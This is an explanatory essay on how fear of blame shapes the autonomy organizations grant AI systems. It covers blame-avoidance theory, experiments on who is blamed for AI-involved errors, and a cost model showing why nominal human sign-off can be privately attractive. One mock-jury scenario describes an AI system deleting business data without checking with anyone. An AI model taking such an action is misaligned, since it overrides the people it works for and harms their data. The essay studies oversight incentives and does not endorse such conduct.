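# How fear of blame shapes how much autonomy organizations give AI systems

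## Blame avoidance and the decision to let an AI system act alone

Blame avoidance means making or presenting decisions in ways that reduce the blame one expects if they go wrong. Political scientists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in governments. The same motive applies to anyone who decides how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do without asking, because they often have to answer for the system's mistakes and get little credit for its successes.

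A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month and has bought a model that predicts which applicants will repay. In trials, the model turned down 200 creditworthy applicants in every 10,000, while the lender's staff turned down 300. The head of lending must decide whether the model may refuse loans by itself or an employee must approve each refusal.

Her choice sets the model's *autonomy*, the range of actions an AI system may take without a person approving each one. Autonomy comes in degrees. For example, she could let the model grant small loans on its own but require a person to approve every refusal. The lender is the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system, and the software company that built the model is the *developer*. An employee who checks the model's output, before or after the letter goes out, is a *reviewer*.

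Suppose she requires approval for every refusal, and there are about 200 refusals each working day. If reviewing a file properly takes half an hour, she needs thirteen reviewers. The lender has *real review* if those reviewers have the file, the training and the power to overrule the model, and do overrule it when it is wrong. She could instead give all 200 refusals to one employee, who would have under two and a half minutes for each and might see only a score. That would be *nominal sign-off*, which is approval by a person who lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome. More time would not necessarily fix this, because people also show *automation bias*, a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

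*Oversight theater* is a broader term for procedures that an organization keeps mainly to show them to others, whether or not they reduce errors. A log of 200 daily approvals can be oversight theater, and so can a committee that meets quarterly to review the log. Nominal sign-off can also come about innocently, for instance when the number of applications triples and nobody hires more reviewers.

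If the head of lending keeps the model from refusing loans and the lender does worse as a result, she has *under-delegated*, meaning she has given the system less autonomy than would produce the best results once all harms and benefits are counted. The model makes fewer mistakes than the staff, but its 200 mistakes might fall mostly on one neighborhood or be harder to appeal. Caution could then be correct, so a low level of autonomy is not by itself evidence of fear.

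### Why avoiding blame can beat claiming credit

Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) gives the classic account of the motive, as it applies to politicians. Weaver started from the claim that voters are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains, which he called negativity bias. As a made-up example, suppose a policy gives 600 voters a benefit of one unit each and takes one unit from each of 400 others, for a net benefit of 200 units. If voters feel a loss twice as strongly as a gain of the same size, the politician responsible gets 600 units of gratitude and 800 of resentment, and ends up 200 units worse off despite the policy's net benefit.

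A politician who understands this will care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. From there Weaver derived a set of strategies that a person interested mainly in good policy, or in credit, would not choose:

- limiting the agenda, so that the dangerous question never comes up;
- finding a scapegoat;
- passing the buck to somebody else;
- jumping on the bandwagon, which means deserting an unpopular position for the popular one.

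He also described "circling the wagons", in which many policymakers share a decision so that none of them takes all the blame.

Politicians will give up discretion to avoid blame, even when keeping it would let them claim credit. The standard example is indexing public benefits to inflation. Legislators who vote on each increase can claim credit for it, but they also have to defend a small increase in a bad year. An automatic formula removes both the credit and the need to defend the decision. Letting a formula decide alone is therefore an old way of avoiding blame, and in some settings the same fear probably leads organizations to give AI systems more autonomy rather than less.

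It is unclear how far the theory carries over from elections to lending. It applies when the audience weighs losses more heavily than gains, and when an official has something to lose and believes the threat is real. (Politicians who feel safe in their seats sometimes do unpopular things openly.) The head of lending has no voters, but her board, her regulator, newspapers and customers can all blame her. Her position may even be worse than the politician's. About 100 people a month would get loans because the model errs less often than the staff, but they would never know that it had helped them. Each person the model wrongly refused would have a refusal letter, so even an audience with no negativity bias would hear mostly about the failures.

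### Hood's strategies and their counterparts in AI

Christopher Hood, a political scientist who specializes in executive government, extended the study of blame from elected politicians to whole organizations. In his public lecture *Risk and Government*, he described blame as the risk that matters most in politics and bureaucracy, and argued that concern with it shapes how officeholders spend their time and structure their organizations, and which routines they adopt. His book *The Blame Game* divides the ways of avoiding blame into three groups, which Boerbaitz sets out clearly in a review of the same title.

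Presentational strategies try to change how people see an event by spinning the story, managing the press or keeping a low profile. A lender does this when it starts calling its model "decision support" the week after a bad loan refusal becomes news. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible by moving duties and jurisdictions between units and people. Buying the model from an outside developer, or having an ethics committee approve it, can serve this purpose. Hood describes four policy strategies, which he also calls operational. They change what the organization does and how, and they matter most here because they determine how much autonomy the AI system actually has.

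The first way to avoid blame is to follow protocol. An official who sticks to the written procedure can say afterwards that anyone in the same post would have done the same. With AI, the procedure may be to follow the model's recommendation. A loan officer, for example, refuses an application because the score was below 600 and the manual says to refuse below 600. The protection a decision-maker gains from having followed a recommendation, a rule or common practice is called *cover*. Officials who decide on early parole for potentially dangerous prisoners already get it from expert commissions, and a model can supply it more cheaply. But in a crisis, people can be blamed for failing to use their judgment. After the London Bridge attack in 2017, parking wardens issued £130 fines to motorists whose cars were stranded, and the public was outraged precisely because the wardens had followed the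 rules.

Herding means doing what everybody else does. A lender herds when it buys the model its competitors use and copies their review arrangements, so that a failure looks like the industry's failure. Herding can discourage autonomy or encourage it. A lender that lets a model refuse loans alone is exposed to blame if no competitor does the same, but once most competitors do, the exposure shifts to any lender that still pays human reviewers and takes a week to answer. If herding is strong, organizations might hold back for a long time and then move together rather quickly, without any change in the quality of the models.

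Hood's third policy strategy pushes risk onto individuals, which Boerbaitz describes as placing the authority for decisions at the individual level. A lender using AI can do this by putting a named employee's approval on each refusal, and a company can do it by telling customers in the terms of use that checking the output is their job. Either way, the organization keeps the benefit of automation while a single person holds the responsibility. If that person has little control over the system, they become what researchers call a moral crumple zone, a human who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure.

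The head of lending's remaining strategy is to abstain, either by forbidding the model to refuse loans or by not buying it. Either way, the model makes no decisions for which she could be blamed. The staff's 300 wrongful refusals a month continue, but because these are already normal, few people will trace them to her decision not to use the model.

### Before the mistake and after it

Avoiding blame for an event that may happen is very different from avoiding blame for one that has happened. Political scientists call the first anticipatory blame avoidance and the second reactive blame avoidance. Let *p* be the chance that a wrongful refusal becomes a public issue, *q* the chance that the issue then has consequences for the head of lending, and *L* the size of her loss. Her expected loss is *p* × *q* × *L*.

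Before anything goes wrong, she can lower *p*, for example by settling complaints quietly. She can also delegate the decision, spread it over a committee, or keep records of human approval, so that *q* will be lower if the story breaks. Once the story is out, *p* no longer matters, and only *q* and *L* are left to dispute in public.

With invented values of 5% for *p*, 40% for *q* and a year's salary for *L*, the expected loss is 2% of a year's salary per wrongful refusal. A log of signatures that halved *q* would cut her expected loss to 1% without preventing any wrongful refusals. From her position, most of the case for oversight theater is that real review might cut her loss by the same amount, by catching half of the errors, but would require paying thirteen people instead of one.

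Anticipatory blame avoidance requires knowing where the dangers lie and having the formal authority to rearrange duties. Managers who design the process have both. The reviewer usually has neither, and so has to rely on whatever defense is available after something goes wrong. People who hide or delegate a decision to avoid blame also cannot easily claim credit if it turns out well. Anticipatory blame avoidance is therefore likely to be more common in fields where failures attract more attention than successes.

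Deflecting blame afterwards may work less well than people assume. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, ran survey experiments on elected executives in crises and found that those who claimed the blame kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because respondents saw them as better leaders. If this holds for companies, blaming the algorithm is a poor public response. But public support is only part of what a manager has at stake. A head of lending is not elected, and her lawyers may worry that accepting blame publicly will be used as an admission in court. The finding also has little bearing on the anticipatory strategies, because a manager who has prepared well may never have to choose between accepting blame and deflecting it.

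### Who inside the organization has something to lose

"Blame" covers at least three things that can fall on different people. Moral blame is the judgment that someone acted wrongly. Career damage is a lost promotion, a lost job or a spoiled reputation. Legal liability is the duty to pay compensation or a penalty. It may rest on *negligence*, meaning that someone took less care than the law requires, or it may be *strict*, meaning that the party must pay for the harm however careful it was.

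Boerbaitz reports that Hood sorted the players of blame games into four groups: the people at the top, the front-line workers who deal with the public, everybody in between, and the world outside the organization. At the lender, these are the chief executive and board; the reviewers; the head of lending and the compliance and risk staff; and the applicants, the press and the developer. Moral blame tends to fall on an identifiable person, here the reviewer whose name is on the letter, though a large enough scandal will reach the chief executive. Career damage probably threatens the head of lending most, because she signed the proposal to use the model. The lender itself usually bears legal liability, since employers in most legal systems are liable for their employees' negligence at work. Medicine is a partial exception because patients can often sue a doctor personally, which is one reason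 doctors practice defensive medicine, ordering tests and procedures to protect themselves.

This split means that an organization and its managers can want different things. The lender can insure itself against damages and average a few bad refusals against thousands of good decisions, but its head of lending can't protect her career in either way. She might turn down a use of AI that would be a good bet for the lender, or accept one that is bad for the lender but easy to defend. The *blame share* is the fraction of the harm from errors that comes back to whoever chooses how to use AI, and it can be quite different for the lender and its head of lending. In any case, the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrongful refusal.

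Hood argued in his lecture that some blame avoidance is good, and that only "the wrong sort of blame-avoidance" needs discouraging. Fear of blame can make responsibility clearer. A manager who expects to answer for other people's errors has good reason to put in writing who may approve what, who checks it and who can switch the system off. That record also helps an applicant with a complaint. Boerbaitz gives a related example from the book, in which an agency director responds to a failure by handing some powers to an advisory board. This may deflect future blame and also make the agency work better.

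Boerbaitz objects to Hood that motives are hard to observe, and the same example shows why. A director who delegates for protection and one who delegates for efficiency will both cite efficiency. Likewise, every lender that requires a human signature will say that the signature is there to catch mistakes, and for some of them this will be true. Behavior is more informative: how much time reviewers get, how often they overrule the model, whether they overrule it when it is wrong, and what changes when the risk of blame changes but the quality of the model stays the same.

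### Three predictions

If fear of blame has a strong effect on how organizations use AI, it should show up in one or more of these ways.

1. Holding back. Deployers will give AI systems less autonomy than the results justify, and the gap will be widest where errors are visible and easy to trace to the person who allowed the system to act. It would count against this if deployers were equally willing to hand over decisions in high-blame and low-blame settings, given similar accuracy and similar stakes.
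2. Following for cover. People will accept AI recommendations that they privately doubt, because a mistake made in agreement with the system is easier to defend than one made against it. Simple trust in the machine can produce the same behavior, so the telling cases are those in which a person's own judgment and the person's recorded decision come apart.
3. Nominal sign-off. Deployers will add a human approval that costs little and changes few outcomes, and they will spend more on recording it than on making it work. Reviewers who regularly catch and correct errors would be evidence against this.

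The predictions conflict, but they need not all hold in one place. Which ones hold depends largely on whom the audience blames. Not letting a machine decide is the safe course if the audience blames whoever allowed it to, while following the machine's recommendation is safer if the audience blames people who depart from it. If a reviewer's signature is enough to satisfy the audience or shift its blame to the reviewer, then for one reviewer's wages the head of lending can automate decisions and still be protected from blame.

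## Who people blame when an AI system is involved in a mistake

The safest course for the head of lending depends on how other people would react if her AI system wrongly refused a loan. Researchers usually study these reactions with *vignettes*, short written stories about a mistake and the parties involved. Each participant reads one version of the story, chosen at random, and rates how much blame each party deserves. If the versions differ only in whether a loan officer worked with a colleague or an AI system, that detail probably caused any reliable difference in the ratings.

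Study participants have blamed people and organizations more, less, or about the same amount when AI was involved in a mistake, depending on whom the researchers asked about and what they compared.

### A loan officer with an AI partner

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the lender's situation. Its four studies of bank-loan errors involved 1,801 native English speakers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first study, participants imagined processing loan applications in a team of two, half with a human colleague and half with an AI system. They then learned that customers had complained of discrimination and that an internal audit had traced the mistake to their team, but not to either member. Each participant rated their own responsibility on a slider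 from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible").

Participants with a human colleague gave themselves 41 points on average, and those with an AI partner gave themselves 48. The later studies varied the mistake and asked some participants about another employee instead of themselves.

| Mistake | Person judged | Points with an AI partner | Points with a human partner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
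| Discriminatory lending (302 people) | Oneself | 48 | 41 | 7 |
| Falsified client finances (602 people, with the next row) | Another employee | 65 | 51 | 13 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Loans too large for the client (296 people) | Oneself | 59 | 48 | 10 |
| Discriminatory lending (601 people, with the next row) | Another employee | 64 | 55 | 9 |
| Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 56 | 45 | 10 |

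(The gaps come from unrounded averages. A summary table in the paper puts the largest one at 14 points, but the averages and test statistics in the text give 13.)

The effect was about as large for a filing error that made another team work some overtime as for falsified finances. It also held when people judged themselves, although they judged themselves less harshly than they judged others. This is somewhat surprising, since an AI partner looks like a convenient scapegoat.

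Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by *perceived autonomy*, meaning how free a team member seems to choose its own actions. This may differ from the autonomy that the organization has actually given the system. When observers cannot tell who made an error, they look for whoever could have decided otherwise. An AI system seems to work within limits that other people set, so the human looks like the one who could have questioned or overruled the result. In the second study, participants also rated the employee's autonomy relative to the partner, at about 71 when the partner was an AI system and 53 when it was a colleague. Statistically, this difference accounted for 5 of the 12 points by which responsibility rose on average.

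Two other explanations had less support. Participants with an AI partner did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth. They saw much less of a mind in the AI system than in a colleague, but how much mind they saw did not predict how they divided responsibility.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Participants rated autonomy just after dividing responsibility, on similar sliders, so their first answer could have influenced their second. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. The responsibility slider offered only two culprits, so participants could not blame the bank, a manager or the developer, and every point not given to the AI system went to the employee. In the first study, people with an AI partner still put slightly more than half of the responsibility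 on the AI. The studies establish that an AI system takes less of the blame off a person than a colleague would.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) directly varied how much freedom the AI system had. About 160 people from Britain and the United States read one of three stories in which an AI system stole money by hacking bank accounts. In the first, the user told it to make money this way. In the second, the user asked only for money, and the AI system chose the method. In the third, the AI system chose both the goal and the method. Participants rated the user and the AI system on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

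When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI system 47. When the AI system chose the method, they gave the user 50 and the AI system 74. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. The fall in the user's blame is hard to interpret, because a user who orders a theft is guiltier than one who makes an innocent request. The AI system's rating is more informative, because it committed the same theft in every version but people blamed it far more when it had chosen the method.

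This fits the idea that people look for whoever made the choice, and it suggests the result in the loan studies could reverse if the AI system visibly acted alone. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles and found that people judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI system that had done the same thing. When they added the developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause too. This reduced the causal role they gave the user but not the one they gave the AI system. A deployer may therefore be blamed somewhat less if it can point to a developer.

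### Jurors who blame the AI system itself

An AI system cannot pay damages or lose its job, so if a jury holds it partly responsible, the court has to assign that share to someone else or leave it out of the calculation. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that share goes in a preregistered experiment with 199 American mock jurors. Each juror judged two of four cases of unintended harm: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that injured a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and deleted business data.

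At first the jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Jurors did this much more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm. The AI system received some fault in nearly 40% of judgments about the manuscript and the deleted data, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet.

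Jurors had different ideas of what they were blaming. One gave the AI system 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35%, but thought it was able to delete the files only because the deployer's settings allowed it. The tendency to blame AI was at most weakly related to how much thought or feeling jurors saw in the AI systems they used in daily life, which agrees with the loan studies.

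The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the victim, the deployer and the user. How much of the AI system's share went to the wrong party depends on who one thinks should have borne it. For example, three jurors in the manuscript case had all originally assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system.

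- The first juror moved the whole 15% to the deployer, which ended up with 55%.
- The second scaled up the remaining shares, to about 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user.
- The third gave the victim 25%, the user 45% and the deployer only 30%, which was less than before.

If a deployer should answer for its AI system as an employer answers for an employee, the second and third jurors both shift blame to the wrong people. By that standard, Nguyen and colleagues found this "blame leakage" in 71 (73%) of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI system. The shifted blame went to the user alone in 31 cases, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If scaling up the remaining shares is acceptable, only judgments like the third juror's count as leakage, and the figure falls to 27%.

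The lower figure is better evidence that jurors actively favor deployers, since a person with no particular view might scale up the remaining shares. The higher figure is more relevant to a victim who wants to be paid, because a larger share for the victim means less compensation, and users often have less money than companies. Nguyen and colleagues use the result to argue for joint liability. Both figures might partly reflect ordinary changes of mind, because no comparison group reconsidered its verdict with the AI system still on the list.

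In the last phase, the jurors learned how the law would convert their fault percentages into payments, and an on-screen calculator showed the payments as they typed. Under some rules, the payments changed sharply at a threshold. One rule, for example, gave nothing to a victim with 50% of the fault. Only 10 of 258 judgments under such rules moved across the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Jurors seem to have cared more about the facts of the story than about who would pay, though such detachment is probably easiest in a written exercise with no real victim.

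When people blame a company's AI system, some of that blame can fall on users and victims, even if the company does nothing to shift it. This is fairly encouraging for a company that wants to avoid blame.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI system found

A reviewer at the lender has a different worry, which is overruling the model and turning out to be wrong. The most direct evidence on this comes from radiology. In 2025 Michael Bernstein, an associate professor of radiology at Brown University, and colleagues published an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented malpractice suits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after treatment came too late. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists,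 study finds* gives the results for the brain case:

- When the story did not mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient.
- When the AI system had missed the bleed too, 50% did.
- When the AI system had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, nearly 75% did.

Making the same mistake as the AI system protected the radiologist from blame only a little, if at all. A radiologist who wrongly disagreed with the system fared nearly 20 points worse than one who erred without an AI system. A radiologist who foresees this has a reason to agree with the system, whatever the scan seems to show.

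Disclosing how often the AI system errs helped the radiologist. Some participants learned its false omission rate, the share of scans it calls normal that are actually abnormal. When both the radiologist and the AI system had missed the bleed, this disclosure reduced the share of participants who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein also reported that people who know AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. His explanation is that many people otherwise assume AI is always right. If so, the penalty for overruling an AI system depends partly on whether the hospital measures the system's error rate and whether jurors hear about it.

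Experiments on cancer treatment found a similar but smaller effect. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the test in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas lay juries decide negligence in American courts.

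In the story, a woman with ovarian cancer got worse after chemotherapy at either the standard dose or a nonstandard one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. Rearranging the American averages by the dose that the patient actually received gives this table:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
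|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreeing with the AI system added 0.42 points whichever dose was given, while giving the standard dose added 0.29. American jurors would apparently give an AI recommendation at least as much weight as normal medical practice. The lowest score came from giving a nonstandard dose when the AI system had recommended the standard one.

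The German physicians, who were more lenient overall, gave clear credit for agreeing with the AI system only when the doctor had departed from standard care, whereas the German public did so only when the doctor had kept to it. Few physicians took part, so this contrast may not be reliable. The 0.42-point advantage is also modest, at only about a quarter of the typical spread in people's answers, and does not amount to immunity from a lawsuit.

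### The same error after two readings

In 2026 Bernstein and colleagues used the missed brain bleed again, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, to test whether the radiologist's working method matters. All 282 participants were told that the AI system had correctly flagged the scan, that the radiologist saw no bleeding, and that the patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half were told that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI system's result. The other half were told that the radiologist had looked at the scan alone first and then again with the AI result.

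Participants had to decide whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, which they were told beforehand means using the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use (AJMC, 2026). When the radiologist had done a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found against the radiologist, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had done two. The error, the injury and the AI system's warning were the same in both versions.

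The participants rewarded a visible procedure, reading the scan twice, although nothing in the story suggested that radiologists who do this miss fewer bleeds, and it had not helped in this case. They could even have blamed the radiologist more, since the second reading gave another chance to find the bleed.

The participants' view is reasonable, since a careful person can be wrong without being negligent. Reading a scan twice takes more work than reading it once, and forming an opinion before seeing the AI result might keep a radiologist from simply adopting it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the researchers did not study the reasons for the effect. The radiologist who read the scan twice both did more work and formed an independent view first, so it is unclear whether jurors value the extra effort or the independence.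 The experiment also did not test a token step, such as signing a form, so it is unknown how little would have been enough to reduce blame.

The result is still a concern for anyone who wants legal pressure to produce real review. Bernstein told AJMC that reading scans twice takes longer but should reduce liability when a radiologist misses something. A hospital could decide that the lower liability justifies the extra time even if the second reading caught nothing. It could also find that jurors give it no extra credit for using a better method if they can't tell that the method is better.

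### Hospitals, judges and public bodies

People may blame organizations differently from employees. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, asked 299 people, nearly all of them in Britain, how responsible a hospital was for harm to a patient. Ratings were highest when an AI system had acted alone (5.80), lower when a physician and an AI system had worked together (5.10) and lowest when a physician had acted alone (4.67). The difference between the highest and lowest ratings was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for this kind of experiment. People were also more inclined to complain or sue when AI had been involved.

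A second study, with 602 people, compared several kinds of collaboration. When the physician and the AI system had worked interactively, the hospital's responsibility rating was 4.87, practically the same as for a physician alone (4.82). When they had worked one after the other, it was 5.38, not reliably different from the 5.59 for an AI system alone. Compared with an AI system working alone, people thus held the hospital less responsible when the physician seemed to be engaged with the system, but a physician who was merely involved at some point made little or no difference. People were also somewhat less inclined to sue after interactive work than after AI alone, but that difference could have been due to chance.

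This is the clearest support among these experiments for the idea that deployers have reason to limit AI's autonomy. It is also a reason for caution about adding a nominal sign-off, provided that the public finds out how the sign-off works. Participants in the experiment read a description of how the physician and the AI system had worked together, whereas real patients generally see only a name at the bottom of a letter.

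People seem to blame governments differently, though the evidence conflicts. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information on citizens’ blame*, asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors by government authorities. Respondents blamed the authorities less when AI had made or assisted with the decision than when officials had decided alone. They blamed the authorities more when given information about how deserving the victims were.

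In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) describe a preregistered experiment in the Netherlands with 2,483 participants. Participants held public organizations equally responsible whether an algorithm or a human had discriminated, but they assigned more responsibility when the organization had developed the algorithm in-house than when it had bought it from outside. Automation alone would therefore not help an agency avoid blame, but outsourcing, one of Hood's agency strategies, appears to help. This could push agencies toward systems that they understand less well and cannot easily correct.

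Many legal scholars have assumed that following an algorithm's advice protects an official from blame and that rejecting it invites blame. In preregistered experiments with three survey samples, about 4,200 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In different versions of the story, the judge had decided alone, followed an algorithm's advice, or rejected it. The first two samples also included versions in which the advice came from a probation officer, or from both the officer and an algorithm.

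In those two samples, respondents blamed the judge slightly more, by 9% of the scale, when the judge had followed the algorithm's advice to grant probation than when the judge had decided alone. They also blamed the judge slightly more, by 6%, when the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice to imprison the driver. The two increases did not differ reliably, and advice from a human officer had much the same effect. In the third sample, neither increase was statistically significant. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had given bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

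The null result might hide opposite reactions that partly cancel out. Respondents who strongly trusted experts blamed the judge much more for rejecting the algorithm than respondents who distrusted experts did. Some evidence, though not very robust, also suggested that people blamed the judge for following the algorithm because they thought a judge should decide personally. An algorithm may therefore protect an official from blame more with some audiences than with others.

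### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. The loan studies compared an AI partner with a human partner. The hospital studies compared AI with a physician, and the main radiology comparison was between agreeing and disagreeing with an AI system. A loan officer could get more blame with an AI partner than with a human partner but still less than an officer who decided alone, a case that no loan study included. Similarly, the radiologist's penalty for disagreeing with the AI system doesn't show whether a patient's family would blame the hospital for buying it.

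The response format also affects the results. When people divide blame on a single slider or in a list of percentages, any blame they assign to the AI system reduces the blame left for someone else. Separate scales don't force this trade-off, and in the judge experiment, which used them, blaming the AI system did not reduce blame for others. So the finding that 36% of mock jurors blamed the AI system does not imply that they blamed the humans around it less.

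Beyond these technical differences, people seem to assign blame according to who had a real choice. This would explain why they hold a loan officer more responsible when the AI system she works with seems constrained, and why they blame an AI system more when it selects its own method. It might also explain the Dutch finding, since an agency that built its own system made more of the relevant choices than one that bought it. If the head of lending calls her model "decision support", blame would tend to shift toward her reviewers, whereas if the model openly refuses loans by itself, observers could blame the model, the lender and the developer.

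Trust in the AI system probably also matters. If people think the system is nearly always right, ignoring it looks careless, so telling them its error rate should reduce the penalty, as it did for the radiologists. The judge's algorithm predicted what a person would do, whereas the radiology system detected something already in the scan. People may accept that a judge can reasonably doubt a prediction but be less forgiving of a radiologist who dismisses a bleed the system found. No experiment described here has tested that explanation by varying the task while keeping everything else the same.

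The difference between the Chinese and Dutch results is harder to explain. It could come from attitudes to government or to AI, but it could also come from the scenarios, since the Chinese study dealt with administrative errors and the Dutch one with discrimination, which many people consider a more serious wrong. Neither team tested its scenario in the other country, so it would be rash to treat either result as the normal public reaction yet.

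### What vignettes cannot show about real blame

Every participant in these experiments knew that a mistake had happened and roughly how. Their answers are therefore evidence about whether a public mistake has consequences for the person in charge (*q* in the earlier formula), but they provide almost no evidence about how likely a mistake is to become public (*p*) or how large the loss would be (*L*). These could easily matter more. The press might cover an AI system's error more than an identical one by a clerk, or the error might go unnoticed because the applicant never learns that a model was involved.

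Real disputes are also more complicated. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, so they only had to judge whether it was reasonable. Carro and Lagnado point out that in actual cases involving AI, the cause of the harm is often difficult to prove. Real jurors listen to lawyers and opposing experts for days, and then have to agree with one another. The parties to most malpractice claims settle out of court and keep the terms private. The outcome then depends on what insurers and lawyers believe a jury would do.

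The samples include paid volunteers from research websites but mostly leave out the people whose opinion matters most to the head of lending: her board and her regulator, who can end her career. They may know more about error rates than the public does and be less impressed by a second signature. They may also want someone below them to take blame that could otherwise fall on them. The German physicians are the only professional evaluators in these experiments, and they were judging a fellow doctor.

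Finally, each participant saw one or two mistakes and no successes, so the results can't be used to test Weaver's claim that losses weigh more than gains. They also don't reflect how making fewer mistakes affects total blame. The lender's model made a third fewer wrongful refusals than the staff. If it refused loans by itself, the head of lending would get more blame in total only if each of its mistakes brought her more than 50% more blame than a staff mistake does. Ratings on a seven-point scale can't be used to tell whether the increase would be that large.

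## A model of the choice between withholding, signing off and handing over

Fear of blame can lead an organization to withhold an AI system, or to have someone sign off on its decisions without really checking them. The choice depends on how much blame each arrangement attracts and how much it costs to run, which a small model can make exact. Suppose an organization makes 10,000 similar decisions a year, and each wrong one does 1,000 units of harm, mostly to outsiders. It can withhold the AI system and leave the decisions to its staff, or it can use the system in one of three ways. All the numbers are invented for illustration and are separate from the lender's error rates given earlier.

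| Arrangement | Errors | Harm from errors | Staff cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 500 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| AI alone | 300 | 300,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| AI with nominal sign-off | 295 | 295,000 | 10,000 | 305,000 |
| AI with real review | 200 | 200,000 | 80,000 | 280,000 |

Social cost is all the harm plus the staff cost, and it is lowest with real review. Real review beats AI alone by only 20,000 units, because the reviewers prevent 100,000 units of harm but cost 80,000. The nominal signature prevents five errors, worth 5,000 units, but costs 10,000, so society would be slightly better off without it.

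So far this is the standard economic model of accidents. In the version that Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, sets out, someone who might injure others spends *x* on care, and an accident doing harm *h* then happens with probability *p*(*x*). The best level of care makes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* as small as possible. An injurer who must always pay for the whole harm faces exactly that sum, and therefore takes the right amount of care. The organization here usually gets back only part of the harm it causes, so its own cost is:

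private cost = blame share × harm from errors + staff cost

The blame share covers lawsuits, lost customers and bad press, converted into units of harm. It is the earlier *p* × *q* × *L* for a single error, divided by the 1,000 units of harm the error causes. If the blame share were 1 in every arrangement, private cost and social cost would be the same.

### Why the signature wins

Now let the blame share differ between arrangements.

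| Arrangement | Blame share | Blame cost | Staff cost | Private cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.1 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| AI alone | 0.8 | 240,000 | 0 | 240,000 |
| AI with nominal sign-off | 0.2 | 59,000 | 10,000 | 69,000 |
| AI with real review | 0.2 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |

Nominal sign-off costs the organization far less than the other arrangements. Compared with AI alone, it lowers the blame cost by 181,000, of which 180,000 comes from the smaller blame share and only 1,000 from making five fewer errors.

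The direction of these blame shares is plausible, but no experiment supports their exact sizes. In the hospital experiments described earlier, participants blamed an organization more when AI acted alone. The loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues give reason to expect that a reviewer would take some blame off the employer. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), clinicians put more responsibility for an AI prescribing agent's mistakes on organizations than on individuals, although the organization in question had developed the agent.

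Nominal sign-off and real review have the same blame share because outsiders, by assumption, cannot tell them apart. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, list "fictional human oversight" among the hidden risks of AI and point out that an organization can keep its reviewers while losing the capacity to scrutinize what the machine recommends. They don't estimate how common this is. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why an auditor might miss the problem. An auditor could use a checklist to check whether the reviewer has had training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. An organization with nominal sign-off could probably pass all three checks. Testing whether reviewers catch wrong outputs would be more informative, but it takes time and research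 skill, and the results from one workplace may not apply to another.

The result depends very little on the large gap between 0.8 and 0.2. With a blame share of 0.2 for the reviewed arrangements, nominal sign-off beats AI alone whenever the share for AI alone is above 0.23. A modest difference in blame is enough because signing takes so little effort.

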